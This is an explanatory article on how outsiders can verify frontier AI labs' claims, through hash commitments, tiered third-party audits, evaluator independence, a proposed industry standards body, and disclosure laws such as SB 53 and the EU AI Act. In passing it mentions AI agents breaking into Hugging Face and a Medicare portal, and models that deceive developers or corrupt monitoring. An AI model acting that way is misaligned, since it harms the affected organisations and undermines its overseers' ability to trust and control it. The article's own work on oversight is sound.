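Cryptographers call the technique a hash commitment. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The one Anthropic uses, SHA-3-512, produces 128 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one. A commitment takes four steps:

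1. The company writes its report, for example a description of a flaw and how to exploit it.
2. It adds a long random string to the report.
3. It runs the whole file through the hash function and publishes the fingerprint.
4. After the maintainer has fixed the flaw, the company publishes the file, including the random string. Anyone can then run the same function and check that the fingerprints match.

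The random string stops outsiders from guessing the contents. If a report contained only the name of one of 1,000 programs and one of 100 types of flaw, an attacker could hash all 100,000 combinations in about a second and see which one matched. With the random string, the attacker would have to guess the string as well. Without it, a short statement such as "the model passed" is easy to guess, though a long, detailed report is still hard.

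Anthropic has used hash commitments for unpatched flaws since April. By November 2, the dashboard that Coopersmith described in May listed 7,349 commitments, one for each finding that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. A new entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings once it has told the software's maintainers about the flaw, and names the project and the type of bug when the period for private repair ends.

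The date on each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or published the fingerprint. To prove that an entry existed in June, an outsider would need a copy of the page that somebody saved in June.

A matching fingerprint proves that the company had the report when it published the fingerprint and has not changed it since. The report could still describe a bug that does not exist or credit the model with work that a person did. It may also be unrepresentative, because the list covers only about a fifth of the 37,966 candidate findings that Anthropic's models had produced by November.

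A company could also commit to many guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by leaving withdrawn entries on the list, where readers can count them.

Hash commitments could have helped with OpenAI's mathematics announcements, which left out how many problems the company had tried without success. OpenAI could have published a hash of its list of problems before its model started work, then revealed the list along with the proofs. Readers could have counted the failures, but they would have had to trust that OpenAI hadn't prepared several lists and revealed the most flattering one. Someone independent would have to inspect the company's internal work to rule that out.

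### What an auditor would see

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines confidential evidence and publishes its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system of such audits for frontier labs in January, three months before the Mythos announcement. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Several of his more than forty co-authors work for organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that might gain business from audits.

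Some proponents of independent audits want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest of the company. A company may have a well-controlled public model and a riskier internal one, or may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. Auditors would therefore look at the company's models, how it uses its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware records could reveal a large training run that the company had not disclosed.

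Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it could catch | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Typically a few weeks with several versions of a model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
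| 2. Moderate | Months with test logs, computing records, incident reports and staff | Careless practices; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas it did not sample; hidden models | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years of access to every model and decision | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Constant monitoring, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

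In January, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already provide the first level, and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier labs. They wanted the leading companies to reach the second level soon. They thought the third would be very difficult and the fourth infeasible without more research.

A first-level audit would be enough to show that a model can write exploits, much as AISI's tests in April showed what Mythos Preview could do. A second-level audit could settle some claims that AISI could not. With the test logs, an auditor could supply the missing number of attempts in Anthropic's Firefox test or check the 46% success rate that OpenAI gave for its agents. Only a third-level audit would provide much assurance that a company had no undisclosed stronger model.

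Audits are slow, however. If Anthropic had hired an auditor on April 7 for a second-level audit, the results would have come months after officials had to respond. An auditor already working inside the company could have checked the announcement before it came out. Brundage and colleagues favor lasting arrangements like this, partly because models change so fast that an audit can be out of date within weeks.

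They also want auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company withholds something without good reason. Outsiders often can't do this because, as Dye showed, a silent company may have no evidence to publish. An auditor who has seen the records knows which tests the company ran, and so can infer more from a refusal to share a result.

It will be hard to find enough qualified auditors. If their number grows too quickly, standards could fall and audits become a formality. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a nonprofit overseer modeled on the body Congress created for corporate auditors in 2002, after the Enron scandal.

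Companies also worry about leaks. They can require auditors to work on company premises, or run tests in a sealed computing environment that protects both the model and the test questions. Anthropic and AISI have tried a sealed environment, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Second-level audits of five labs at $1 million each would use up half of CAISI's annual budget, but any of the leading labs could easily afford its own. However, an auditor paid by the lab it audits has a reason to please it.

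### Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, faced the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. They sold the grades to investors until around 1970, then began charging the borrowers, partly because investors could copy a published grade without paying for it. A public AI audit would be hard to sell to its readers for the same reason.

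Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks wanted top grades for securities built from home loans, and could take their business elsewhere if a rating agency was too strict. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those it graded in 2006, 83% were later downgraded.

The agencies had also underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, so the fees were not the only possible cause. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang found more direct evidence of bias in a 2012 study of 916 complex debt securities. A leading agency had often been more generous than its own model implied, and the securities that gained most from this were later downgraded more severely.

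A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more truthful. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in who paid.

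AI auditors might be under more pressure than either of these groups because they have so few potential clients. If all clients pay the same fees, an auditor that works only for the three leading labs loses a third of its income when one leaves, compared with 2% for an auditor with fifty clients. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to diversify their income, but a specialist in frontier AI has few ways to do that.

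A large consulting firm depends less on any one client. In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the company. Accenture can do without Anthropic's fees, but it is also tied to Anthropic through a partnership, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to large businesses. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

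Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on the dangers of AI. Such ties might lead an evaluator to exaggerate a danger, while fees might lead it to play the danger down. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would do little about this bias if most qualified evaluators came from the same movement. Publishing the methods and evidence would help more, because people with other views could then check the conclusions.

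### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources said the companies feared embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

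According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, the companies described their position more mildly. Anthropic said the evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential details but did not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

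The fear of leaks is reasonable, but both proposed protections have drawbacks. Employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. If the ban on working at two labs applied to whole organizations, evaluators could not compare labs, and each would depend on one lab for access.

Redactions are harder to settle because a trade secret may also be evidence of a risk. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research allowed OpenAI's redactions to their August report on the Hugging Face attack, and changed its structure, emphasis and tone after receiving the company's comments. The researchers said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions without marking the omission.

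Marking the cuts is useful because readers who know that something is missing can trust the report less on that point. It would be a much bigger problem if a company could remove a conclusion or stop evaluators from mentioning its cuts. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Regulators could then judge whether the company had cut more than it needed to protect its secrets.

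### A standards body for the industry

Some of these arguments would be easier to settle if an outside body set the terms for every lab. On July 14 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that regulates US brokerage firms under SEC supervision.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes how the proposed watchdog would work. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and the watchdog would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including open models and those from other countries, would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Most of the watchdog's board would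 be independent of the industry.

Fortune (2026) reported that Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft soon endorsed the idea. Amodei instead wanted a federal agency that could block a release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He compared it to the agency that regulates aviation.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also saw the parallel with credit ratings. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so both know the government's side of testing well. The three warned that even if a board has more public members than industry members, as FINRA's does, its priorities can still drift as the public members acquire other interests.

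Under this proposal, AI companies could fund shared testing equipment, but none of their money would go toward deciding what counts as safe. Institutions that serve the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Each lab would also have to commit several years of funding and access together, including access to undeployed models, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

Access to undeployed models matters because a body that sees only models awaiting release could miss the most dangerous ones. FINRA had a comparable blind spot. It and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud, which took place in an investment-advice business FINRA had no authority to inspect.

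#### The plan without the government

In September, news outlets reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing a standards body. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) traced the talks to Hassabis's essay. Gold (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

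Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, attributes this to opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. They decided to set up a group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

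The authority would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release, and certify auditors. The companies had not settled whether the authority would run tests itself or leave them to CAISI. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face evaluation at first. Some people in the industry still feared that the authority would make it harder for open-source developers to compete, since it would decide which models needed testing.

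Without government backing, the authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. US law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC has to approve most of its rules. An AI lab that disliked the new authority's findings could leave. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers, and that Bill Gates had called self-regulation insufficient for AI. The authority might still help if it certified auditors strictly and published their conclusions, because a lab that left would then attract suspicion.

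### What the laws require

Laws can force companies to disclose information even if they don't want outside scrutiny. The main laws mostly cover safety plans and incidents, and only partly cover announcements of what a model can do.

| Law | What developers must disclose | Who receives it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and critical incidents within 15 days | The public, or the state's emergency office for incidents | The attorney general can sue, but the law requires no audit |
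| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and critical incidents within 72 hours | The public, or the state for incidents | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Broadly the same as in California | Broadly the same as in California | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93, enforceable since August 2026 | Documents, information and access to models, on request | The European Commission | The AI Office or experts it appoints |

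#### The state laws

SB 53 deals with misleading public statements more directly than the other laws do. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance.

However, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model would have to contribute in one of a few ways, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws was about the model's ability, so the ban may not cover it, though it would be more likely to cover a claim that the model could bring down the banking system. The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

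The maximum fine is $1 million, even for a clear violation. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are tiny compared with the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it sold shares. Securities law is a much stronger deterrent for a company planning a share sale.

The reports on new models may be more useful than the fines. A large developer has to summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved, so a company that used none has to say so. The developer may redact trade secrets, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The reporting duty applies when a developer makes a model available to others, so it probably applied to Mythos Preview even though Anthropic never put the model on general sale.

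Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit is too slow to help officials in the days after an announcement, and an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its safety plan will not confirm how well its model performs. But auditors who return every year will learn where the records are, so they could check a particular claim more quickly if asked.

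Congress has passed no comparable law. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as Rubio-Licht noted in September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. For now, federal testing follows the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409.

#### The European powers

The EU's powers come closer to letting a public body check a capability claim. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the information it needs to judge whether a developer complies with the law. Under Article 92, its AI Office can have a model evaluated if that information is not enough, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. The office can ask for both the model and its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

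The AI Office could therefore ask for the test results behind an announcement like Anthropic's in April. The fine of up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, also applies to incorrect or misleading answers. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

That penalty applies to what a company tells the Commission, not to what it tells the press. The Commission would also have to keep trade secrets in the answers confidential, so the public might learn only that officials were satisfied, as with the classified American tests. The Commission's powers apply mainly to models on the EU market, so they probably don't cover a model that an American lab keeps for its own staff.

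### Trusting companies and checking them

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for California's approach in SB 53. Scott Singer was the lead writer, with Ziosi and eleven others. They write that governments face a dilemma because rules written too early may lock in bad policies, while rules written too late may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know the most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies can then verify what the companies report.

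This is a sensible way to start when nobody knows which safety practices work best. It also suits capability claims fairly well, because a company that has to publish its tests gives outsiders something specific to challenge. But the approach depends on verification, and SB 53 provides for less of it than the report's title suggests. Ziosi and the other writers acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The state must also decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and which incident reports to deal with first.

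Under SB 53, an incident is generally critical only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal in 2026, so the company may not have had to report either break-in to California. A shorter reporting deadline would not have changed that, and the deadline only starts to run when the company discovers the incident.

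California could require companies to report any unauthorized entry into another organization's systems. That would have covered most of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer, but the state would also have received reports of many minor cases. Officials would need enough technical staff to identify the serious ones.

The state has to compete with the labs for those people. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-writer, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.
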